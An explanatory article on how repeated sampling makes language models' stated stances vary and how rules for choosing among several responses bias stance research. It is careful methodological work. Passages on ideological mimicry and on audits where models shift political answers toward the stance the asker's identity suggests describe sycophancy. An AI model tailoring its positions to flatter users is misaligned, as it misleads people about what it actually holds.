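# Choosing one of several sampled responses when studying a language model's stance

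## Why a model gives different answers to the same question

Large language models, the computer programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by continuing text. Someone who asks a model the same question several times will usually get different answers. Often only the wording differs, but on a contested question, such as whether the law should allow assisted dying, one answer may argue in favour, another may argue against, and another may decline to take a side.

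Getting different answers to the same question complicates research on a model's stance, meaning the position a response takes on a question (for, against, neutral or refusal). A response is one complete answer to one prompt, the text the researcher sends. Researchers who send the same prompt several times under the same settings, which is called repeated sampling, need a selection rule to decide which responses to analyse, quote or count. One such rule is "generate three responses and analyse the second". Whether a rule distorts a finding or only makes it noisier depends on how the responses come to differ.

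### Drawing one token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Software then turns the scores into probabilities, and a component called the decoder picks one token to add to the text. These steps repeat with the longer text until the response is complete.

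Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, set out the arithmetic. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, a number that the researcher or the provider sets. To pick a token, the decoder in effect lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number in that range, and takes the token on whose stretch the number falls.

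Their worked example has four candidate tokens with made-up scores. Only the temperature changes from column to column, and the probabilities are rounded to whole percentages:

| Score of the token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| −1.0 | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. In this example, about 36 draws in 100 at temperature 1 still pick a token other than the most likely one. A response of several hundred tokens needs one such draw for each token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible probability, but enough sensible ones remain that two long responses seldom match word for word.

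### How one token can turn an answer

Most draws change only the phrasing. A few change more than that, because the model computes every later score from the text so far, including what the decoder has just added.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's response to "Should the law allow assisted dying?" begins with "Yes" 55 percent of the time, "No" 25 percent and "This" 20 percent, and that 98 percent of the "Yes" responses, 2 percent of the "No" responses and 40 percent of the "This" responses end up in favour. Before the model samples the first token, the chance of a response in favour is 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.40, or about 62 percent. Afterwards it is 98, 2 or 40 percent, depending on the token. The first token therefore usually comes close to settling the stance, and the paragraphs that follow mostly argue for it.

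In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such tokens in the output of a version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For each question, they generated one base response and recorded which other tokens the model might have produced at every position. Wherever an alternative had a probability of at least 5 percent, they substituted it for the original token and had the model write 30 new continuations from there. They used a second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to extract the final answer from each continuation. This let them estimate how likely each final answer was at every point in the base response, and they identified "forking tokens" with a statistical test for abrupt changes in those probabilities. The procedure used about a million tokens per question, so they tested only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

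In one case, the model had to identify the actress a question referred to. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the base response continued with "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. If the decoder had sampled "Robin" instead, the continuations would have been different. Sometimes the outcome changed at a token with no obvious bearing on the answer. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely result depended on whether the model opened a bracket.

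The share of questions with at least one abrupt change ranged from 63 percent, in a task about joining the last letters of four names, to zero in CoinFlip, a very simple puzzle and the only task with yes-or-no answers. None of the seven tasks asked for an opinion, so the experiment shows that a single token can change an answer, but not how often this happens on contested questions.

It also doesn't generally support the idea that responses fork early. Many forks fell in the middle of a response or near its end, partly because the prompts in six of the seven tasks had the model reason before answering. A response that opens with its verdict is more likely to fork at the start. Many current models write out their reasoning, often hidden from the user, before the visible answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the decoder also produces this reasoning token by token, so the draw that settles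 a stance may occur in text the researcher never sees.

An opening answer does not fully determine the rest of the response, either. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) prints ten responses that GPT-4, another older OpenAI model, gave at temperature 1 to a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. The right answer is Clarissa. Two responses open by naming her and eight open by naming Keira, whom the puzzle describes as the oldest in her family. Several of those eight then reason that Keira's brother must be younger, and one concludes that the answer is Clarissa. The answer recorded for that response would depend on whether a reader used its first sentence or its last.

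### Why temperature zero and a fixed seed do not settle it

There are two ways to make a model repeat its answer. One is to set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so software treats this setting as a special case and always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The other is to keep sampling but reuse the same random draws. A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence of draws. Both methods work only if the model, the prompt, the software and the numerical calculations stay the same.

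On a shared commercial service, the same prompt can produce very slightly different token scores from one run to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to the way servers group requests. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with demand, affects the order in which the server adds numbers. That order can change the result because computers store numbers to limited precision. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. These differences usually have no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, they can change which one ranks first, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains. The model then continues from a different text.

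Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. They got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical. Researchers who rent access to a model can't apply this fix themselves, because it has to be made on the server.

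Fixing the seed does not always make a model's answers repeatable either. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, put questions about compass directions to six models of that year and found no combination of temperature and seed that made every model give the same answers each time. The exception was a small Llama model running on their own computer, which always gave the same answers once they fixed the seed. They also sent one benchmark 90 times to nominally the same version of GPT-3.5 through two hosts, Microsoft and OpenAI. The average scores were 0.833 and 0.840, a small difference but larger than chance would readily explain. Microsoft warns that longer outputs are generally less repeatable even with a seed, as one would expect if each extra token is another opportunity for a near-tie.

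Several recent models no longer support these settings. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the interfaces programs use to send prompts, marks the seed as deprecated and states that "Determinism is not guaranteed". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out the temperature unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also ignores the temperature, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Researchers studying these models have to accept the variation in responses. Where temperature zero is available, it is best understood as another way of selecting one response from all those the model could give.

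### The steps of a stance study

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stands on assisted dying. The work might go as follows.

1. **Write the prompts.** The researcher settles on the question and its wording, perhaps in several versions.
2. **Generate *k* responses to each prompt.** Every request starts a new conversation, so that no response can influence the next. Here *k* is 3.
3. **Select.** The researcher keeps the second response and sets the first and third aside.
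4. **Code.** A reader, or another model acting as judge, assigns the selected response to a category under a written scheme, for example "in favour".
5. **Interpret.** The researcher moves from the codes to a claim about the model, and what exactly that claim is about needs care of its own.
6. **Quote.** The researcher picks passages to show readers what the model wrote.

Some older models could return several responses to a single request at step 2. OpenAI says its newer models reject the parameter that allowed this, so getting three responses now takes three requests.

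Selection comes early in this sequence, and the later steps use only the responses it keeps. A colleague can find careless coding by coding the same responses again, but even careful work at steps 4 to 6 won't reveal that the first and third responses disagreed with the second. For example, the first three of the ten puzzle responses from Swoopes and colleagues, in printed order, open by naming Keira, Clarissa and Keira. A researcher applying the second-of-three rule to them would have recorded "Clarissa", even though the model opened with Keira in eight of the ten responses.

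A researcher can code all three responses before selecting one, in which case the selection affects only which response gets quoted. The order of these steps also determines what the selection rule can take into account. A fixed-position rule, such as "the second of three", uses only the order of generation, so it can be applied before anyone reads the responses. A content-dependent rule, such as "the clearest of three", depends on what the responses say, so it requires reading all three. A study may well use both, coding the response in a fixed position and quoting one chosen for its wording.

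The problem remains when a researcher generates only one response. Swoopes and colleagues observe that chat interfaces typically present a single response to each question. A researcher who copies that response into a spreadsheet is recording one random sample from the answers the model could have given.

### Two meanings of "selection bias"

In the technical literature on language models, "selection bias" also has an unrelated meaning. In multiple-choice testing, it refers to a model's tendency to select an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Suppose a prompt offers "(A) allow assisted dying" and "(B) prohibit it". If the model answers A, and still answers A after the researcher swaps the two options, the letter or position is driving the answer rather than the content.

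In a study that picks one response out of several, "selection bias" has its older statistical meaning: the way the researcher chose the material makes it unrepresentative of the whole. Even if the model answered evenly, a researcher who always keeps the most forceful response will get a skewed picture.

The two problems need different checks. A preference for option A is present in the probabilities from which the decoder draws, so it affects every response, and the researcher has to shuffle the options because analysing all three responses instead of one will not remove it. A skew from choosing among responses arises after the model has finished writing, and the researcher can detect it by coding the discarded responses too. This second check takes more work with free text than with test questions. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out that it is trivial to tell whether two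 answers are the same in a multiple-choice benchmark, where each answer is a single letter. Two essays on assisted dying can take the same stance with hardly a sentence in common, or share their first hundred words and then diverge.

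## What a claim about a model's stance can mean

At the end of a stance study, the researcher turns a set of codes into a sentence such as "the model supports assisted dying". A reader could take that sentence in at least five ways:

1. A user who asks about assisted dying is likely to get a response in favour.
2. "In favour" is the model's modal stance, the stance it takes most often on that prompt.
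3. The model's average position falls on the side in favour.
4. The model's responses stay close to that position, with little spread.
5. The model can produce a response in favour at all.

These claims can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose 40 percent of a model's responses are in favour, 35 percent are against and 25 percent are neutral. The modal stance is "in favour", but most users will get a response that is neutral or against. If a response in favour counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and one against as −1, the average is 0.05, which is close to neutral. The spread is wide, and the model can produce responses both in favour and against.

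### What evidence each claim needs

The first claim is about the stance rate, *p*, which is the probability that a response to a given prompt, under given settings, takes a given stance. Researchers can estimate *p* by repeated sampling, and about 100 responses will usually give an estimate within ten percentage points of it. A single response, scored 1 for "in favour" and 0 for anything else, is also an unbiased estimate, provided the selection rule ignores what the responses say. This means that if many researchers each generated and scored one response, their scores would average out at *p*. But one researcher's single score rules out very little, because even a model that argues in favour only one time in ten will sometimes produce a 1.

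To establish the modal stance, a researcher needs enough responses to show that one stance is the most common. In *MILLSTONE*, a benchmark of contested issues, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) recorded both the most common stance across repeated trials and its share of the outputs. That share is also the chance that a single response matches the modal stance. In the invented example from the previous section, where 62 percent of responses favoured assisted dying, a single response would have a 38 percent chance of not matching the modal stance. A researcher would need about 45 responses to have a 95 percent chance that most of them were in favour.

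Ten responses may not be enough either. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgments about healthcare, 19 model configurations rated each case ten times. The most common rating typically made up between 63 and 84 percent of the ten, depending on the question. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used the most common answer from ten runs as each model's answer, but notes that another set of runs could produce a different one.

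To report a model's average position, researchers need a scale and a rule for handling refusals, which have no natural place on it. One response gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average for its prompt. Sampling more responses reduces the noise, but the average may still describe the model poorly. A model that argues strongly for a policy half the time and strongly against it the other half has a neutral average, a position it never takes. Averages across topics have the same problem. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, cite earlier work in which apparently moderate overall positions hid opposite extremes on particular topics.

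A single response can't show spread, which is the difference between responses. The researcher also has to decide which kind of spread the claim is about. Sampling variance is variation among responses to the same prompt under the same settings, while wording variance is variation among responses to different wordings of the same question. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, using ten different prompts for each combination. Most of the variation was among those ten passages, and it hardly shrank when they set the temperature to zero, so they attribute it to wording. If they had sent one of those prompts ten times instead, they would have missed most of this variation.

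One response does prove the fifth claim if the reader has coded it correctly. But one response against assisted dying does not show that the model can't argue in favour. If 59 responses in a row contain no argument in favour, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that the stance rate is below 5 percent, but not that it is zero.

The range of positions a model can express is also a poor guide to the position it usually expresses. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had more than two dozen models write essays on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. The models wrote first without an assigned role and then in eight extreme political roles. Two older models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-v2, both came out close to the centre without a role, but across the assigned roles GPT-4's positions covered 45 percent of the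 compass and DeepSeek-v2's covered 6 percent.

### Two models with the same total

Researchers often put many questions to a model and add up the answers. Suppose two hypothetical models each answer "for" or "against" on ten policy questions. The wavering model is equally likely to give either answer on every question. The firm model always answers "for" on five particular questions and "against" on the other five.

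| | Wavering model | Firm model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected "for" answers, one response per question | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Expected questions on which two responses agree | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Expected questions on which three responses agree | 2.5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chance that two responses agree on all ten questions | about 0.1% | 100% |

With one response per question, both models have the same expected total. The wavering model's actual total will vary from run to run, but a total of seven would not show that it wavers, because a different firm model might be for on seven questions and against on three. Any list of ten single answers is what some firm model would give every time. A second response to each question tells the models apart. A researcher who generates three responses and analyses only the second already has this evidence but doesn't use it.

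The arithmetic is short. If the stance rate on a question is *p*, two responses disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is one half for an even split and zero for a fixed answer. Let *m* be the average stance rate over all the questions and *d* the expected share of questions on which two responses disagree. The variance of the stance rates from question to question is then

*m* − *m*² − *d*/2

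For the wavering model this is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, because every question has the same rate. For the firm model it is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, the largest possible value. With one response per question, we can estimate *m* but not *d*.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) studies the same problem with coins of unknown bias. If someone flips each of many coins twice, and the four possible results each turn up about a quarter of the time, almost all the coins must be close to fair. The paper also proves that *t* flips per coin carry no information beyond the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *pᵗ*, where *p* is a coin's probability of landing heads.

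So different models can still look the same with three responses per question. Suppose two more invented models each answer eight questions. The first gives its favored answer 75 percent of the time on every question, favoring "for" on four and "against" on the other four. The second is always for on one question, always against on another, and evenly split on the remaining six. For both models, the expected number of questions on which all three responses agree is 3.5, and the expected number with each possible split of responses is also the same. With four responses per question, the expected share of unanimous questions is 32 percent for the first model and 34 percent for the second, a difference that would take a great many questions to detect.

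Real models are firm on some issues and divided on others. Triedman and Shmatikov found that responses were at least 95 percent one-sided for 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue when the prompt supplied no arguments. Claude Opus 4's responses were evenly split on whether Ronald Reagan was an effective president, while the other models consistently said that he was. Triedman and Shmatikov wrote six neutral templates for their questions, so some of that split may come from differences in wording.

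### The objection that a model has no stance of its own

All five claims assume that there is something to measure, given enough responses. One objection is that a model has no stance independent of how the question is asked. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, made a version of this argument against studies that used the Political Compass Test. The test has four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed used prompts meant to force the model to pick one. Without such a prompt, none of the ten models they tested picked an answer every time, and four never picked one at all.

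They then asked the questions in ten slightly different ways, at temperature zero to suppress sampling variance. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, did so on 14. The majority answer also changed from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral.

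Those models are now several generations old, and Röttger and colleagues thought later ones might be more stable. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on ten political topics. They looked for what they call ideological mimicry, a shift in the model's stance towards the position that the user's words or background suggest. In one test they changed only politically loaded terms, for example asking about "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, changed sides in 16.9 percent of matched pairs, and the three closed models did so in 4.2 percent. Of the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, and the other two in at most 0.9 percent.

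Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that these terms are not exact synonyms, so a model whose answers change with the term may be responding to a real difference in meaning. Telling the model about the user also had a large effect, even though the question stayed the same. In the eight models with enough usable responses, the gap between answers to self-described liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues conclude that "political stance is not a fixed property of LLMs".

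Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found a similar effect from adding one sentence to the prompt. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of questions. When it began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent. This matters for the first of the five claims, because what "one user" is likely to see depends on who the user is. Sampling more responses to the plain prompt would have made the 70 to 77 percent figure more precise, but it would not have shown how much the answers change with the asker.

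### Defining a stance under stated conditions

This evidence counts strongly against a stance that holds however the question is asked, but much less against a stance under stated conditions, such as a particular wording, language, model version and description of the user. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to such conditions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that a standard benchmark can estimate the stance a model expresses under a reference condition. Törnberg and Schimmel describe the left lean they found under the default prompt as real.

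The share of variation attributed to the model also depends on what the researcher varies. Bućan and colleagues gave seven models a range of political personas and found that the persona accounted for 88 to 93 percent of the variation on their two main axes, and the identity of the model for less than 3 percent. They note that the persona's share is high partly because they chose personas to span the political range. They also cite an audit by Sakhawat and others that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, and in which the identity of the model accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation.

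Defining a stance relative to conditions still requires a test that a model can fail. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) provide one in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They use ProbVAA, a set of 239 policy statements from voting advice applications (online questionnaires that match voters with parties) in seven European countries. For each prompt, they generated 30 responses, discarded the unclear ones and calculated the share that supported the statement. They then resampled the responses 1,000 times to get a 95 percent confidence interval for that share. The model passed only if both 0.45 and 0.55 lay outside the interval, which is stricter than excluding only 0.5, an even split. With 30 usable responses, about 22 have to be on the same side for the model to pass.

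The model also had to take the same stance when they paraphrased the statement or reversed the order of the answer labels, and the opposite stance when they negated the statement or inverted its meaning. They counted a statement as reliable only if the model passed every test. Of the six models, all now old, Llama 2 70B passed the sampling test on more than 80 percent of statements, and two of the smaller ones passed it on only about 40 percent. All six were less consistent on negated and inverted statements than a comparison group of six students, who were not perfectly consistent either. So someone can have a stance in the ordinary human sense and still be somewhat sensitive to wording.

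Passing the sampling test shows a model's most common stance across a stated set of wordings, but it doesn't show that the model is firm. A model that supports a statement in three quarters of its responses can pass, and a researcher who looked at only one response would see the opposite stance a quarter of the time.

Other researchers use different criteria. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models about politicians' social media posts through five multiple-choice prompts and two open-ended ones. They accepted a multiple-choice stance only if at least four of the five prompts agreed and none gave the opposite answer, and they checked it against the two open-ended responses. Because they set the temperature to zero for the multiple-choice prompts, this criterion tests stability across wordings and formats but gives little information about sampling variance,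 whereas ProbVAA tests both.

Criteria like these remove the cases in which the model wavers. A study that reports results only for the statements that pass will make the model look firmer than it is, unless it also reports how many failed. Filtering can also bring back the problem of the two models. For each policy area, Ceron and colleagues subtract the share of possible disagreements from the share of possible agreements, counting only reliable statements. A score near zero can mean that the model firmly supports some policies in the area and firmly opposes others, or that hardly any of its answers were reliable. To separate the two cases, they mark every policy area in which a model averaged fewer than six reliable statements.

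## How each selection rule changes the result

Suppose a model argues in favour of assisted dying in 30 percent of its responses to one prompt (a stance rate *p* of 0.3). A researcher sends the prompt three times and records a single stance. The chance of recording "in favour" ranges from 3 percent to 66 percent, depending on the selection rule.

The values of *p* in the worked examples are invented. Unless the text says otherwise, the three responses are independent given *p*, so if you already know *p*, knowing the stance of one response doesn't help you predict the others.

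### Four rules for three responses

The simplest rule is to keep the response in a fixed position, such as the second. That response is in favour with probability *p*, the same as if only one response had been sampled. Choosing one of the three at random gives the same probability. If "in favour" is scored as 1 and anything else as 0, the variance of the score is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.21 here.

Other rules combine the three responses. A researcher might record "in favour" if any of them takes that stance. The chance that none does is (1 − *p*)³, so this rule gives "in favour" with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. A stricter rule might require all three to be in favour, which happens with probability *p*³.

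A third option is to go with the majority, which is in favour when two or all three of the responses are. The odd one out can come first, second or third, so the chance that exactly two are in favour is 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding *p*³, the chance that all three are, gives a total of 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| The researcher records "in favour" if | Probability | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
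| the second response is in favour | *p* | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.950 |
| any of the three is in favour | 1 − (1 − *p*)³ | 0.657 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| most of the three are in favour | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 0.216 | 0.648 | 0.993 |
| all three are in favour | *p*³ | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.857 |

Only the first rule gives the stance rate, but the others can be right for other claims. One response in favour shows that the model can produce that stance, and a majority is evidence about the modal stance. At *p* = 0.6, the majority of three responses matches the modal stance 65 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a single response. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 73 percent for nine responses, calculated from the same kind of formula.

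Reporting the majority stance as if it showed what users see understates less common stances. A stance that appears in 30 percent of responses wins a majority of three only 22 percent of the time, and in larger samples it would almost never win. One remedy is to report the disagreement next to the result. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, using three paraphrased versions of each question. It recorded the majority stance and added an asterisk wherever at least one version produced the opposite stance. On the Kashmir dispute, eight of the nine models sided with India, but seven of those eight results carry an asterisk. The asterisks reflect wording variance as well as sampling variance, because the three versions were worded differently.

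The choice of rule hardly matters when a model's stance is consistent across responses. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), ten configurations of five models each gave three responses to each of 100 moral scenarios. The yes-or-no verdict differed among the three responses on at most seven scenarios per configuration, and the four rules give the same verdict on all the others. Three of the five models ran at temperature zero, which probably made their verdicts more consistent.

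Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of stating opinions, often report results under two of these rules. "Pass@*k*" counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, and "pass^*k*" only if all of them do. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 tasks in one group. It solved 54 percent of the tasks at least once and 31 percent all three times.

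The gap between selection rules widens with more attempts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, 20 times each. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 52 percent of single attempts. It solved 89 percent of the tasks at least once and 11 percent every time. The rule also affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 percentage points on single attempts, but by 30 points when all 20 had to succeed.

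### What "the second of three" requires

The second response is an unbiased sample if the researcher chose that position before reading any responses and the responses are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. For example, the sequence "for, against, against" must be exactly as likely as "against, for, against". Every position then has the same chance of holding a response in favour. Responses from separate requests to an unchanged model are normally exchangeable, but responses from a single conversation may not be.

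Keeping only the second response is unbiased, but it discards two thirds of the evidence already generated about this prompt. Averaging the scores of all three responses also gives *p* in expectation, but with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/3. At *p* = 0.3, averaging lowers the standard deviation from 0.46 to 0.26.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and the difference matters for the other three rules. For example, a service might send each researcher's session to one of two versions of a model with equal probability, where one version is in favour 60 percent of the time and the other never is. Within a session the responses are exchangeable but not independent, because a first response in favour shows which version is answering. The second response is still in favour 30 percent of the time overall. But the "any" rule gives 0.468, compared with 0.657 for independent responses. The majority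 rule gives 0.324 instead of 0.216, and the "all" rule gives 0.108 instead of 0.027.

The same thing happens when researchers average over prompts with different stance rates, and the effect can be large. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4 percent of the problems on an average run. If every problem had that success rate, the agent would solve 88 percent of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5 percent all five times. The actual figures were 52.9 and 15.5 percent, because the agent nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed others. So putting an average stance rate into the formulas in the table will exaggerate the difference between the "any" and "all" rules.

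Researchers who have more responses than a rule needs can calculate the rule's effect directly by counting every possible set, as Bjarnason and colleagues do for their figures. Suppose three of ten responses to a prompt are in favour. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. At least one response is in favour in 85 of those sets, a majority in 22, and all three in one. The "any" rule would therefore record "in favour" 71 percent of the time, the majority rule 18 percent and the "all" rule 1 percent. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks that uses the same count, states that for such a figure to also predict the results of fresh attempts, the attempts must be independent and follow the same probabilities, given the task and the settings.

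### Picking from a scale

Many studies grade stance on a scale, for example from −3 (strongly against) to 3 (strongly in favour). Suppose the grades for one prompt follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Always choosing the response in the same position, such as the first, still gives the right average. Choosing the most favourable of three responses gives a higher average, and the size of the shift can be derived in a few steps.

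1. Measure grades in standard deviations from the mean. The difference between two independent grades is then normal with standard deviation √2, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is 2/√π, or about 1.128.
2. Three numbers have three pairwise distances. The two shorter distances add up to the longest, so the distance from the lowest number to the highest is half the sum of all three. On average that is 1.5 × 1.128, or about 1.693.
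3. The bell curve is symmetric, so on average the highest grade lies as far above the mean as the lowest lies below it. Each is half of 1.693, or about 0.85 standard deviations, from the mean.

If a model's true average is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 1, a researcher who always keeps the most favourable response will report about 1.05, and one who always keeps the least favourable will report about −0.65. They would disagree about whether the model's stance is favourable or unfavourable, though both quoted genuine responses. Generating more prompts would not help, because the shift does not average out across prompts.

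A preference for forceful responses in either direction is harder to notice. If a model's true average is neutral, the most extreme of three responses is equally likely to fall on either side, so the average stays at zero. But the selected response lies 1.33 standard deviations from neutral on average, compared with 0.80 for a single response, so the model seems about two thirds more opinionated than it is.

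The median, or middle grade, is a safer choice. For a symmetric distribution it has the right average, and it is less noisy than a fixed position:

| Result taken from three responses | Variance (single response = 1) |
|---|---|
| The second response | 1 |
| The median grade | 0.45 |
| The mean grade | 0.33 |

The exact variance of the median is 1 − √3/π, so reporting the median grade is about as precise as averaging 2.2 responses. The median grade also belongs to an actual response that the researcher can quote, while the mean usually doesn't.

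This advantage depends on the grades clustering around a centre. If the only grades are 0 and 1, the median of three is the majority grade, so the formula 3*p*² − 2*p*³ applies and the median has the same bias as the majority, while the mean remains unbiased. A model that argues strongly for a policy in some responses and strongly against it in others is close to that case.

### The most representative response

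Researchers who want the response that best represents the others can measure how similar each response is to the rest and keep the one with the highest average similarity. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes this method, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, as picking the most central point in the set.

If two responses with the same stance resemble each other more than either resembles a response with the opposite stance, choosing the most similar of three responses gives the same stance as majority rule. When the stances split two to one, each response in the majority has one close neighbour and the third response has none, so the software always picks one from the majority. As a result, a stance with a rate of 0.3 is selected only 22 percent of the time.

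The result is different if responses can be neutral, because the rule can then make a divided model look moderate. Suppose a model supports a policy 40 percent of the time, opposes it 40 percent of the time and is neutral 20 percent of the time, and that its neutral responses share some arguments with both sides. If a sample of three responses contains one of each stance, the neutral one is the most central. Across all possible samples of three, the rule returns a neutral response about 30 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent of responses that are neutral.

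*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example of such a compromise pick. A customer complains about a router that keeps losing its connection. The model is told to write either repair instructions or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of the six candidate responses shown, two give instructions, three are emails and one mixes the two. The standard similarity rule picks the mixed response, the only one that doesn't follow this instruction.

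Another test used 3,000 sets of responses, built to differ in purpose, emotion or format, to check whether the selected response was the best representative of its own group. It was in 36 percent of cases with one common measure of similarity and 48 percent with another. None of these groups was a stance, so the percentages don't carry over to opinion research, although the mechanism does. Similarity scores also respond to format and tone as well as position, so the most central essay on assisted dying may be central because of its layout.

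A human reader who picks "the most typical" response can judge stance directly, but needs some idea of what is typical. If that idea comes from the three responses, the reader will usually pick one of the two that agree, which again amounts to the majority rule. If it comes from earlier experience with the model, the reader may treat an unexpected response as a fluke and pick one that fits the expectation. Either way, the minority position disappears from the results. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how models and people allocate donor organs, warns that "collapsing disagreement into one output can suppress minority viewpoints". The warning is about models that advise on medical decisions, but it also applies to a study that prints only the typical response.

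### The clearest or the fullest response

A researcher who needs a response to analyse closely may prefer the clearest or the longest one. If responses that take one stance tend to be clearer or longer, choosing on that basis will favour that stance, even though neither criterion is about stance.

The formulas for "any" and "all" give the limits of that effect. Any rule that picks one of three responses can pick one in favour only if at least one of the three is, and must do so if all three are. With *p* = 0.3, the probability of picking a response in favour is therefore between 0.027 and 0.657. Keeping the longest response reaches the upper limit if responses in favour are always longer than the others, and the lower limit if they are always shorter. If length is unrelated to stance, the probability is 0.3, the same as picking by a fixed position.

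A moderate preference already makes a difference. Suppose that within any set of three, each response in favour is twice as likely to be picked as each of the others. There are three cases to add up:

- Exactly one response is in favour (probability 0.441). Its weight is 2 against 1 + 1 for the others, so the pick is in favour half the time.
- Exactly two are in favour (probability 0.189). Their combined weight is 4 against 1, so the pick is in favour 80 percent of the time.
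- All three are in favour (probability 0.027), and so is the pick.

The total is about 0.40. A preference that the researcher may never have noticed has turned 30 percent into 40 percent.

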